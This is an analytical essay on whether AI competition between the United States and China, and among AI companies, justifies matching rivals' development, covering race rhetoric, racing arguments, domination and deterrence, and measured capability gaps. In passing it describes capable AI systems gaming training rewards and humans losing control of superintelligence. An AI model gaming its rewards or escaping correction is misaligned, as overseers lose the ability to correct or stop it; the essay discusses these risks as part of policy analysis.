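# Does competition from rivals justify matching their AI development?

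## What does it mean to match a rival in AI?

Matching a rival in artificial intelligence (AI) means doing what the rival does because the rival does it, whether that is developing AI as fast, using it for the same purposes or adopting the same lower standards. The idea comes up mostly in arguments about frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. A few companies build them, mostly in the United States (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta) and China (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba), and both governments treat the technology as a source of national power. When critics ask any of these companies or governments to slow down, or to keep AI out of some use, a common reply is that somebody else would go ahead anyway.

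Governments give that reply about other governments. On 13 September 2026, a reporter asked President Donald Trump whether the AI industry should slow down or face regulation. Trump answered that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins", according to AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). The day before, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had urged the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up.

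AI companies cite competition from other companies as a reason to match them, and Anthropic is an example. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's safety policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026 with its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which has an appendix titled "Commitments Related to Competitors". It argued, in a passage quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made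 little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Individual workers can reason the same way about a job, with the next applicant as the rival. An engineer who has doubts about a project may decide that if she turns it down, the company will hire someone else, perhaps someone less careful.

### Terms the debate relies on

Much of the fear of rivals concerns systems that developers expect to build later. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI at least as able as skilled people at almost all cognitive tasks. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets a higher bar, requiring an AGI to equal the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. In a 2023 survey, 2,778 experts collectively estimated a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung,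 2026) reports that the expected date has moved closer quickly since then. Many people now expect AGI within a decade, and a few think it is already here.

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at almost all cognitive tasks. Some researchers expect it to follow soon after AGI, because AI systems could by then do the research that produces better AI systems, a feedback loop called an "intelligence explosion".

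Since September 2026, "superintelligence" has had a second, official meaning in Washington. Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", and the definition in his order, reproduced in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, refers to the existing statutory definition of AI. A federal document about "super intelligence" may therefore be about any machine-based system that makes predictions or recommendations. Giella (2026) found in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some agencies still write "AI". AI developers mostly still use "superintelligence" in its older sense.

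Alignment means making an AI system act as its developers and users intend. This is difficult partly because developers train systems with rewards that stand in for what they want, and capable systems often find ways to collect the reward without doing what was intended. If alignment failed in a powerful enough system, the result could be loss of control, meaning that people could no longer correct or stop it. Rendall and colleagues treat this as a danger separate from a rival's victory, since a system that nobody controls threatens the country that built it along with everyone else.

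In international relations, a "security dilemma" is a situation in which steps one state takes for its own safety make others feel threatened and arm in turn. The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) apply the idea to AI in *The AI Race Isn't Real*. They argue that when one country invests faster, the other sees a sign of aggressive intent and invests more in response, which then seems to confirm that the threat was real.

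### Four kinds of matching

People use "keeping up" for at least four different acts, and a government or company can do one of them without the others.

*Building equally capable models.* In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. This kind of matching can be quick. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, and DeepSeek released a comparable one, R1, four months later. According to Arbel and Tokson, OpenAI kept its methods to itself, but competitors could tell from the release alone that the approach worked.

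Matching a rival can mean releasing models as fast. A company can train a model and then hold it back for testing, so how fast to release a model is a separate decision from whether to build it. Anthropic's original pledge covered both. The pressure to release quickly is commercial. The leading companies change places on the performance rankings from month to month, and a firm that spends a few extra months on testing may release a model that is no longer the best.

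*Putting AI to the same military or surveillance uses.* Google pledged in 2018 not to use AI for weapons, but dropped the pledge in February 2025 while arguing that democracies should lead in the "global competition" over AI (Abiri 2025, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*). In the war between Russia and Ukraine, both armies now deploy drones that can identify and destroy targets without explicit human permission. Surveillance is different because many people who want America to stay ahead want this because China uses AI to control its population, and they would be appalled if America did the same.

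Matching a rival can mean dropping rules that the rival lacks. Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win. Senator Ted Cruz said in 2025 that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". That May, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Supporters warned that America would otherwise lose to China, but the ban never became law.

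China softened its 2023 rules on generative AI by removing a blanket licensing requirement from the draft, but it kept mandatory algorithm filings, security assessments and strict controls on content. Much of this serves political censorship, which a democracy would not want to copy. Still, if the American government scrapped filing or assessment requirements to keep up with China, it would not be following Chinese practice.

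Matching also differs from racing, which means letting the aim of getting there before others drive one's AI development. A company may want to stay level with its competitors without wanting to be first. Racing also includes actions that are not matching. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that an actor set on reaching AGI first has reason to avoid rules that slow its own work and to slow its competitors down, for example by denying them something they need. A leader can also race with nobody ahead of it. The US president says America is in the lead, so the United States would partly be matching a forecast of what China will do.

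### "AI race" language from 2017 to 2026

Talk of an AI race predates the current generation of AI products. In July 2017 China's State Council set a goal of making the country the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. That September Russian president Vladimir Putin told students that whoever led in AI would rule the world. In October 2018 Xi Jinping told the Chinese leadership to "occupy the high ground" in core AI technologies. By then companies had also adopted the theme for domestic purposes. Mark Zuckerberg's prepared notes for his Senate testimony in April 2018 included the point that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies.

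Abiri says the frame took over AI policy from 2022 onward. In July 2023 Amodei told a Senate subcommittee that a pause in American development would hand power to adversaries. The same month China's ambassador to the United Nations accused "a certain developed country" of pursuing technological hegemony. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in a widely read essay that the free world's survival would be at stake in the race to AGI.

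In 2025, winning an AI race became official American policy. Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI soon after taking office, and in July his administration issued *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*. The plan opens with the statement that America "is in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence" and describes itself as the "roadmap to win the race". The fuller text, in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), promises to cut "red tape" and steer federal AI money away from states with burdensome rules, but it also proposes research into how to understand, control and test AI systems.

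The theme appeared in both American parties and in China. In his farewell address in January 2025, Joe Biden insisted that America, not China, must lead in AI, though he also asked for safeguards. In March OpenAI warned the American government of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". In April Xi Jinping urged officials to master high-end chips and foundational software, but also warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" from the technology.

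By 2026 the industry's leaders and the White House disagreed over whether to slow down. On 12 September Amodei called for developers to stop competing for technical supremacy, accept outside scrutiny and slow down together, and for democracies to negotiate with authoritarian powers as well. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed him, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. Trump called the industry's warnings "a hoax" and argued that the country could not slow down because of China. In the same few days, his former AI adviser David Sacks argued that a company could slow down whatever its competitors did, and told the companies that if their unreleased models frightened them they should do so and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". Amodei's position had changed less since 2023 than the headlines suggested, because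 both times he objected to one party slowing down alone.

### The argument step by step

Slogans such as "whoever wins AI wins" compress an argument with several parts. Written out, it runs roughly as follows, where "it" may be a model, a weapon, a surveillance system or a looser set of rules:

1. The rival will build it, whatever we do.
2. It would be bad for the rival to have it alone.
3. If we build it too, we prevent that bad result or soften it.
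4. Building it costs less, in money, risk and harm, than the result it prevents.
5. So we should build it.

The claim that a rival will build an AI system whatever we do is a factual forecast, and evidence about the rival's plans, money and chips bears on it. But our own choices can affect the outcome. In a security dilemma, the rival may build faster because we did, and then "whatever we do" is false. Whether building the system ourselves would prevent the harm is also a factual question, about cause and effect.

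How bad it would be for the rival alone to have the technology is partly a factual question and partly a moral one. Vice President J.D. Vance has said that if America paused, Americans could end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", which combines a prediction about what China would do with the undisputed judgement that slavery is wrong. The moral part depends on whom the result would be bad for. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum separate the view that a nation should race because winning serves its own interest from the view that it morally ought to race because its winning would be much better for the world. Washington and Beijing can both hold the self-interested view, each treating the other as the rival, but the moral view can be true of at most one of them. Anthropic's statement belongs on the moral side because the harm it describes is a less safe world, although pausing alone would also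 lose the company customers.

Weighing the risks also mixes fact with value. Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, publicly declared that the risks of moving too slowly in military AI outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment. Checking that claim requires estimates of both risks and a view about how to weigh a small chance of an irreversible catastrophe against a larger chance of a military setback. The conclusion that a country should match its rival also depends on a moral assumption that people who make the argument rarely state, that it is right to do whatever leads to the lesser harm. Someone who thinks a certain weapon is wrong to build under any circumstances can accept every earlier step and still reject the conclusion.

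Much of the case for matching a rival depends on what one expects AI to do, even before ethical questions arise. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) sorts expert opinion into three camps. The "dominance" camp expects the first builder of superintelligence to keep control of it and gain overwhelming power over everyone else (a decisive strategic advantage), and the case for matching is strongest on this view. The "extinction" camp expects people to lose control of superintelligence, in which case a second builder would not reduce the harm. The "replacement" camp expects AI to take over much human work without upsetting the military balance, so a rival's lead would be a problem similar to a lead in any other major industry.

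The strength of the argument also depends on what is being matched. It is most plausible for capability, because a comparable model might deter a rival or help a state find weak points in its own networks before an attacker does. It is very weak for domestic surveillance, because monitoring one's own citizens does not protect anyone from the rival's monitoring. It supports dropping rules only if those rules slow developers significantly, which Abiri disputes.

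Even if every step of the argument holds, the conclusion doesn't yet follow, because the choice is seldom only between building the system and doing nothing. A rival's powerful AI may be a strong reason to respond, for example by protecting power grids from cyberattack, guarding one's own models from theft or seeking an agreement on military uses. It is a reason to copy the rival only if copying would work better than those responses, or if they would fail without it.

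## What is the strongest case for keeping pace?

The case for matching a rival is strongest if a country that falls behind in advanced AI, unlike in other technologies, may never be able to catch up. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said as much on 8 September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US' Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*: "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this." He suggested that America's large defence budget would not help. NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'* quotes his conclusion: "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause." On this view, hardening power grids or negotiating treaties would achieve little without keeping pace, because a rival with vastly better AI could get past the defences and would have little reason to negotiate.

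### The racing view

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call this position "AGI Racing" and find four assumptions behind it:

- It is technically feasible to build AGI soon.
- Whoever controls AGI while competitors lack it gains a decisive strategic advantage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined this in 2014 as an advantage "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination".
- A nation's security and prosperity depend crucially on who gets that advantage.
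- Somebody else is already racing, or probably will.

The best-known account of how AI would let one country dominate others is Leopold Aschenbrenner's *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence to provide billions of automated scientists and engineers, each smarter than the best human ones, inventing weapons day and night. A country that had them could make a century of military progress in less than a decade. He compares this to the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army but the American-led coalition had a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be equally decisive, and that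 in an intelligence explosion "a lead of mere months could be decisive".

He does not expect nuclear weapons to protect the losing side. Better sensors could find submarines and mobile launchers, tiny drones could sabotage them, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile.

The leading country might gain a decisive strategic advantage through economic growth alone, without using force. Davidson considers this possibility in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), though he calls it speculative.

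Aschenbrenner argues that it matters who wins because superintelligence could make a dictatorship permanent. Dictators have always depended on soldiers and police who might refuse orders. A ruler with an obedient robotic police force and near-perfect lie detection would not have that problem. Aschenbrenner says he believes in democracy because he does not know what the right values are, and democracies can find and correct their mistakes, so his worry does not rest only on American values being better.

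*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes Amodei on a second danger. He expects AI projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party to run alignment risks that American companies are trying to prevent. A Chinese lead could then be a disaster even if China never tried to dominate anyone.

Supporters of racing often make three further arguments, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum include to answer the strongest version of the view. One is that it is better to have AGI sooner because it could cure diseases and make people much richer. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. This is a serious reason to move quickly but not a reason to beat rivals, since a cure helps patients whichever country discovers it.

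Another argument is that alignment researchers need frontier models, because results from weaker ones may not carry over and powerful ones may also do some of the research themselves. Amodei thinks this was a good reason not to slow down in 2023, when studying alignment on the available models was like doing experiments on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He now thinks the same reasoning is a reason to slow down, because researchers can learn so much from current models that an extra year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the risk. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum similarly argue that if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of models before the next one replaces it.

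The last supporting argument is that an intelligence explosion could turn a small early lead into a very large one. This is less hypothetical than when Aschenbrenner wrote. Amodei says AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it is getting better at building the next generation of AI.

Aschenbrenner also argues for racing on safety grounds. He thinks neither side in a close race would dare to slow down, whereas a country with a two-year lead could use part of it, for example by stopping for six months to check that its systems were under control. He considers a treaty "fanciful" because the gains from cheating would be too great. In his view, Cold War arms control was stable because each side kept thousands of warheads, so a secret crash programme could not have changed the outcome. A secret AI programme could change the outcome if a lead of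 a few months were decisive.

Sarah Kreps gives a different reason for speed in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). She argues that reaching AGI sooner could make relations between states more stable, because most of the danger comes from the long period before it arrives, when nobody knows what the technology can do and governments may miscalculate.

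### The Race to the Top

AI companies have their own version of the argument, about other companies as well as China. Amodei writes that refusing to build AI "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers", but he also thinks that rushing is reckless. His middle way is a "Race to the Top", which he explains in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The idea is that a careful company publishes safety techniques that others can adopt. It also attracts good researchers, so competitors who want to hire the same people have to improve their own practices. When recruits tell Amodei that they chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that once a few do, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists can have the same effect. Amodei denies that "Race to the Top"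 means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

The company has to be near the front for this strategy to work well, because competitors have little reason to imitate a firm that isn't taking their staff or customers. Amodei says it still works, but less powerfully, for a company that isn't leading. He admits the main drawback, that "being ahead also accelerates the field". When a careful company releases a stronger model, its competitors have a reason to hurry, which leaves everyone less time for safety work.

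Whether this is a good trade depends on which effect is larger, and Amodei doesn't measure either. His evidence is his own experience of hiring and Anthropic's record, which he thinks supports the strategy despite "many mistakes". He is not a neutral judge. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is currently winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and he questions whether the industry should regulate itself. Anthropic also dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026, which fits the theory poorly because in that case the less careful companies influenced the careful one.

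Amodei replies that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. He also wants laws that would apply to the whole industry, which suggests he doesn't think setting a good example is enough.

### Would a lead of months bring domination?

A very capable AI system might not let its owner dominate a rival whose AI is almost as good. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI progress as a series of capability levels. The advantage may depend on the size of the gap, so that a country at level 30 could dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. The racing view seems to assume instead that at some level, AI beats everyone who is even one level behind.

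Scott Alexander makes a similar point in *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, published on Astral Codex Ten when GPT-4 was new. He thinks AI is like stealth bombers rather than nuclear weapons, except in the most extreme scenarios. When America first had nuclear weapons, its enemies had only ordinary bombs, but when it first had stealth bombers, its enemies had planes that were slightly less stealthy.

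A country also has to turn a better model into better weapons. Bauschard notes that AI-driven drones require minerals, factories, energy, engineers and supply lines, and that a country could have the best model while its rival had stronger robotics. Aschenbrenner answers that superintelligence would solve robotics too, and that robot factories would then build more robot factories. That may be true eventually, but it would take longer than a lead of a few months allows.

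Another doubt is whether even an enormously superior state could dominate others. Mateusz, writing for the research organisation Convergence Analysis, cites the American wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where a much stronger country failed to get the political result it wanted. He also mentions North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose few inhabitants have stone-age technology and have violently resisted contact. But he acknowledges that outsiders would gain nothing by conquering North Sentinel, and in every example there were things the stronger side was unwilling to do on moral grounds. A ruthless state might do them. The examples are therefore better evidence that a democracy would struggle to use its lead than that it has nothing to fear from a rival's lead.

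A lead also has to last. RAND researchers describe two views about this. On one, AGI spreads like earlier technologies, and rivals catch up by investing and imitating. On the other, AGI is different enough that the leader could entrench itself permanently. There are several ways to catch up:

- *Distillation*, which means training one model on another's outputs. On the day Bessent spoke, American agencies accused DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens (the units of text that models process) from American frontier models.
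- *Theft*. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote in 2025 that AI companies stood at about level two or three on a five-level scale of cybersecurity, where level five means being able to stop a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state.

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can take most of it overnight.

Aschenbrenner agrees about the problem and proposes to "lock down the AI labs". A participant in the LessWrong discussion of Davidson's essay argued that spying is too slow to matter. Leaks and espionage happen at ordinary human speed, so if AI made a country's progress 100 times faster, the flow of secrets to its rivals would not speed up to match. This seems right about secrets that spread through gossip and people changing jobs, but it is less convincing about stolen models because, as Aschenbrenner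 says, a country that stole an automated AI researcher could start its own intelligence explosion.

The thief would still need computers to run it on, so computing power may be the racing side's best reason to expect a lasting lead. Parrack estimates that America has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. He calculates that a leading American company with 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart might do research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. But this lead comes from chips and data centres, and a country can keep it without rushing out its newest model.

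James Fearon, also writing for Perry World House, argues that nuclear powers will still be able to destroy each other after AGI arrives. According to Rendall and colleagues, he reasons that countermeasures could defeat the methods Aschenbrenner describes, and that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome those countermeasures. Nobody can settle this now. Rendall and colleagues compare people speculating about it to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.

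Even uncertainty about deterrence is dangerous, because a government that fears losing its deterrent may act on that fear. According to *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), foreign governments might expect the United States to use a decisive strategic advantage to undermine their countries' survival, and might accept a risk of nuclear war to prevent it. Aschenbrenner also expects "tremendous" incentives for first strikes. He proposes that once the United States is clearly going to win, it should offer its rivals a deal, promising not to interfere in their affairs and sharing the peaceful benefits. But that is when a rival would have the most reason to attack, and it would have to trust a promise that the United States could soon break without consequence.

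Still, it isn't obvious that anyone would attack. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over research that looks harmless, although they think this could change if an intelligence explosion were visibly under way.

Supporters of racing mainly answer these doubts by pointing to an intelligence explosion. If progress became fast enough, a lead of a few months would grow to many levels of capability before any rival could copy, steal or attack anything. But the leader has to stay in control of its systems to dominate with them, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that an intelligence explosion makes losing control more likely. Alexander goes further. He thinks that if an AI system became godlike overnight, its builders would have no chance to correct it along the way, and it would no longer do what they wanted.

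The argument has a serious difficulty, because the faster AI improves itself, the more a short lead matters but the less time the leader has to make sure the AI is under control. Aschenbrenner answers that a two-year lead solves both problems, because the leader could slow down at the critical moments and still finish first. That position is coherent, but it is an argument for a long lead and does not help a country that is only a few months ahead.

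### What would winning look like?

A race has a finish line, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the only plausible one in AI is a decisive strategic advantage. They remark that nobody talks about a GDP race. If no such advantage exists, the country that comes second can catch up later, so losing is much less frightening.

Gwern's *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races* asks what the winner would do with its lead. Suppose America gets AGI a year before China. China then knows that AGI is possible, panics and starts a crash programme. America could use the year to hack or bomb Chinese AI projects, sell China the technology, or just enjoy rapid economic growth until China catches up. Gwern doubts that supporters of racing have chosen any of these, or that a real government would carry out the drastic ones. He thinks the leaders of the Manhattan Project should have asked what they would do with their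 lead once it was clear that Germany and Japan had no serious rival project. Once America had the bomb, the Soviet Union was guaranteed to want one.

Aschenbrenner's deal is one answer to Gwern. Another is the "entente strategy" that Amodei proposed in 2024, in which a coalition of democracies gains military superiority and offers to share the benefits of AI with countries that support it. Aschenbrenner cites the nuclear non-proliferation regime as a precedent, since America helped other countries with peaceful nuclear technology in return for their not building weapons. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty dates from 1968, when the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China already had the bomb. It is a precedent for stopping weapons from spreading to more countries, but provides little evidence about whether a leader can keep its main rival from getting them.

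Davidson's economic route might also be an answer to Gwern, if the leader could grow so quickly that nobody ever caught up. One participant in the LessWrong discussion thought stopping the technology from spreading would take a large coordinated effort, such as a coup by a small group or a determined attempt by an American-led bloc.

Supporters of keeping pace can also make their case without assuming that any country could use AI to dominate the world. Bauschard, who is critical of race rhetoric, accepts that America can't just stop developing AI while China continues. If China builds better drones, America needs drones and defences that can counter them, as it does with aircraft and missiles. This argument supports matching rivals rather than racing them, and it requires only that a rival might gain a dangerous capability, such as cyberattacks that America could neither detect nor recover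 from.

I think this is the most defensible version of the argument, but it justifies much less. A country can keep up in cyber defence without being first to superintelligence. Its government also has some way to judge when it has done enough, because it can check whether its defences work against the particular threat.

A country that raced for domination and failed could end up worse off than one that had only tried to keep up. Mateusz describes how this might happen. Both sides would build ever more powerful military AI, but neither would dare to strike first, and the result would be a long stand-off like the Cold War in which any proxy conflict could escalate.

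### Could anyone be trusted with that much power?

Aschenbrenner's argument about dictators applies to every government. Checks on power work partly because officials, soldiers and police can refuse illegal orders, and a president with a perfectly obedient robotic army would not need their cooperation. Aschenbrenner writes that it will be difficult "for anyone to resist the terrible temptation to use this power". Rendall and colleagues object that an American monopoly on superintelligence could therefore empower dictators inside America. Racing might make that more likely because it encourages secrecy, and voters can't hold a government to account for a programme they don't know about.

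Supporters of racing can reply that a democracy need only be substantially less likely than an authoritarian state to abuse such power, even if it would not be safe with it. Aschenbrenner also wants an alliance of democracies to hold the lead, which would give several governments some influence over how the power was used. This reply is reasonable, but it depends on the condition of those democracies when they win and on whether the allies would have any real control over systems America had built.

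Alexander argues that if AI went well, it would create so much wealth that it would hardly matter who was in charge. He says Xi Jinping put Uyghurs in camps because he feared a revolt, and a ruler whom nobody could overthrow would have no such fear. Aschenbrenner accepts that the Chinese Communist Party might behave responsibly with superintelligence, but he thinks the history of similar dictatorships gives little reason to count on it. Aschenbrenner's view seems safer, since Alexander's requires people to rely on the goodwill of a ruler they could never remove.

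Aschenbrenner's argument also requires the winner to use its lead for safety. Rendall and colleagues doubt that it would, because the Trump administration has announced that it wants global dominance in AI but has shown little concern about alignment. Some recent evidence points the other way. Amodei reports that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommended steps similar to his proposal for placing independent evaluators inside AI companies. He also reports that the administration has set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but neither measure commits the government to slowing down when it matters.

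### National interest and moral right

Even if racing serves a nation's interest, it is morally right only if the nation's victory would also be much better for the world. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give the example of liberal democracies, which might leave other countries alone or help them become democratic.

The benefit to the world has to be large enough to justify the extra danger that the race creates, and most of the people exposed to that danger live in countries that aren't racing and have no say. The required justification also depends on the winner's methods, so a plan that involves disarming a nuclear power by force needs a much stronger one than a plan to develop better medicine first. Mateusz separates the claim that American dominance would be good, other things being equal, from the claim that racing is the best way for America to make its values prevail once other countries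 have reacted. Someone can accept the first and reject the second, since America could finish ahead of China and still be worse off than if nobody had raced.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue mainly against the self-interested claim, and say the same arguments undermine the moral claim because it is more demanding. That doesn't necessarily follow, because a country could have a duty to race, even if racing would harm it greatly, if that were the only way to stop a monstrous regime from ruling the world. But the risks they stress most, such as loss of control and nuclear war, would harm people everywhere, so those risks also count against the moral claim.

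The racing side's best reply is that those risks exist anyway. If a less careful rival will build superintelligence whatever anyone else does, a careful country adds little danger by racing and gains a chance to improve the outcome. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't say whether a country should race against an opponent who is certain to race. They think no opponent is certain to, and that racing makes an opponent more likely to race. The moral claim is especially vulnerable to this objection, because a country might still profit from winning a race it had started, but it could hardly claim that its rival had left it no choice.

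## Are the rivals racing, and how close are they?

Whether the United States has to match China's AI development depends on how close Chinese developers are to American ones and whether they are trying to overtake them. The size of the gap matters even to people who want to slow down. In his September 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian countries, because Chinese projects would otherwise pull ahead.

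### The gap in late 2026

The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since 2023, every model at the top of the index has come from the United States. Chinese developers have taken between four and fourteen months to reach the same level, with an average of seven. These figures cover models released up to about the end of 2025, so the average describes the past few years better than the present.

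Most recent estimates compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed models, which developers keep on their own servers. This is a reasonable stand-in for comparing China with the United States, because the best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American, though Alibaba has kept some of its largest models closed and a few American companies release open-weight models. On the same index, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026.

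The shortest recent estimate comes from the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka (2026), whose *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* finds the first publicly available closed model to match an open-weight model's score. On 3 December the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and its successor, Fable 5.2, had since scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

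The gap is wider in cybersecurity. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found for Epoch AI that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Britain's AI Security Institute put the lag at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that the lag had been six to ten months for most of 2025.

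Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, which draws on a report in *Wired*, describes a test in which Vals, a company that evaluates AI, had models try to break into simulated company networks. An OpenAI model available only to approved users completed about 81% of the objectives, and a DeepSeek model that anyone can download completed 73%. The gap was larger in the harder scenario, where the attacker had to get from one company's network into another's. The OpenAI model completed 27 of 31 objectives in that scenario, and the DeepSeek model completed 21. But an attempt with the DeepSeek model cost two or three dollars, compared with 17 to 46 dollars for the OpenAI model.

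Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the performance gap between the top American and Chinese models at only 2.7%, according to Caixin Global (2026). Chinese commentators prefer this figure to other estimates of the gap.

### Why the measures disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from when the lag is measured. When Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the model was 64 days behind by Raschka's method. A month later it was 93 days behind, although the model had not changed. A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until the follower releases something better, so a figure from release week makes the follower look closer than it usually is.

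The measured gap also depends on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found open models four to six months behind on the public ones but eight to ten months behind on the private ones, whose questions outsiders can't see. Public test scores can overstate a model's ability because its developer can train it on similar questions, or the test questions can get into its training data by accident.

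This may be why people disagree about the same model. By Raschka's method, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when Moonshot released it in the summer of 2026. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, thought it was at least four months behind and probably six. He pointed out that all its published scores came from running it at maximum effort, and expected it to do worse in practical use than on benchmarks. He was judging while few people had access to the model, but his estimate agrees with the pattern in the private tests.

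The 2.7% figure is the hardest to interpret, because a percentage depends on where the scale starts. On Epoch's index, for example, the average gap between open and closed models in 2026 was eight points, or roughly 5% of a score of 150. Epoch equates that gap to four months of progress and compares it to the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If Epoch added 100 points to every score, the percentage would shrink even though the models were the same.

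A lag in months is easy to understand, but the gap in ability it represents depends on how fast models are improving. The nonprofit METR measures models by the length of the tasks they can complete with a 50% success rate, counted in human working hours. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used METR's data to estimate that open models were 4.4 months behind closed ones. Closed models were doubling their task length every 5.5 months, so they could handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models could (2 to the power of 4.4/5.5). If they had been doubling it every three months, the same lag would have meant tasks 2.8 times as long. Mowshowitz makes the same point when he says that "the months are denser now".

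Mozilla also calculated that open models were doubling faster, every 3.9 months. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about eleven months. There are reasons to doubt that they will hold. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has described the report as partly advocacy, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Catching up is also easier than overtaking, since a follower can train on the leader's outputs, a method called distillation. Mowshowitz thinks distillation from Anthropic's models clearly helped Kimi K3, though he says it is far from a full explanation of the model's performance.

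None of these methods counts unreleased models. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private, which could make the real lead longer or shorter than the public one.

Chinese models were probably about three to seven months behind American ones in late 2026, and further behind in hacking and perhaps in practical work. The American lead is short, and these measurements can't show how long it would last if American companies slowed down.

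### Is China trying to get there first?

Some Chinese developers are as open as American ones about wanting superintelligence. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told the company's cloud computing conference that AGI was only a beginning and the goal was superintelligence. His roadmap ended with AI systems that improve themselves. But Wu was speaking for a company with cloud services to sell, and his plan was not a national programme.

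Chinese experts have also rejected American appeals to slow down. On 30 November 2026, Amodei and Altman published essays about the speed of AI development and said their companies had slowed some of their own work. Two days later, at a forum in Hong Kong, Gao Wen replied that "Development is paramount." Gao directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and belongs to a national committee that advises on AI strategy. The *South China Morning Post* reported the debate, and *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) gives Gao's remarks at more length. He did not want regulators to hold back development because of "one concern or another", and would restrict only systems that can exceed their original design or change their own objectives.

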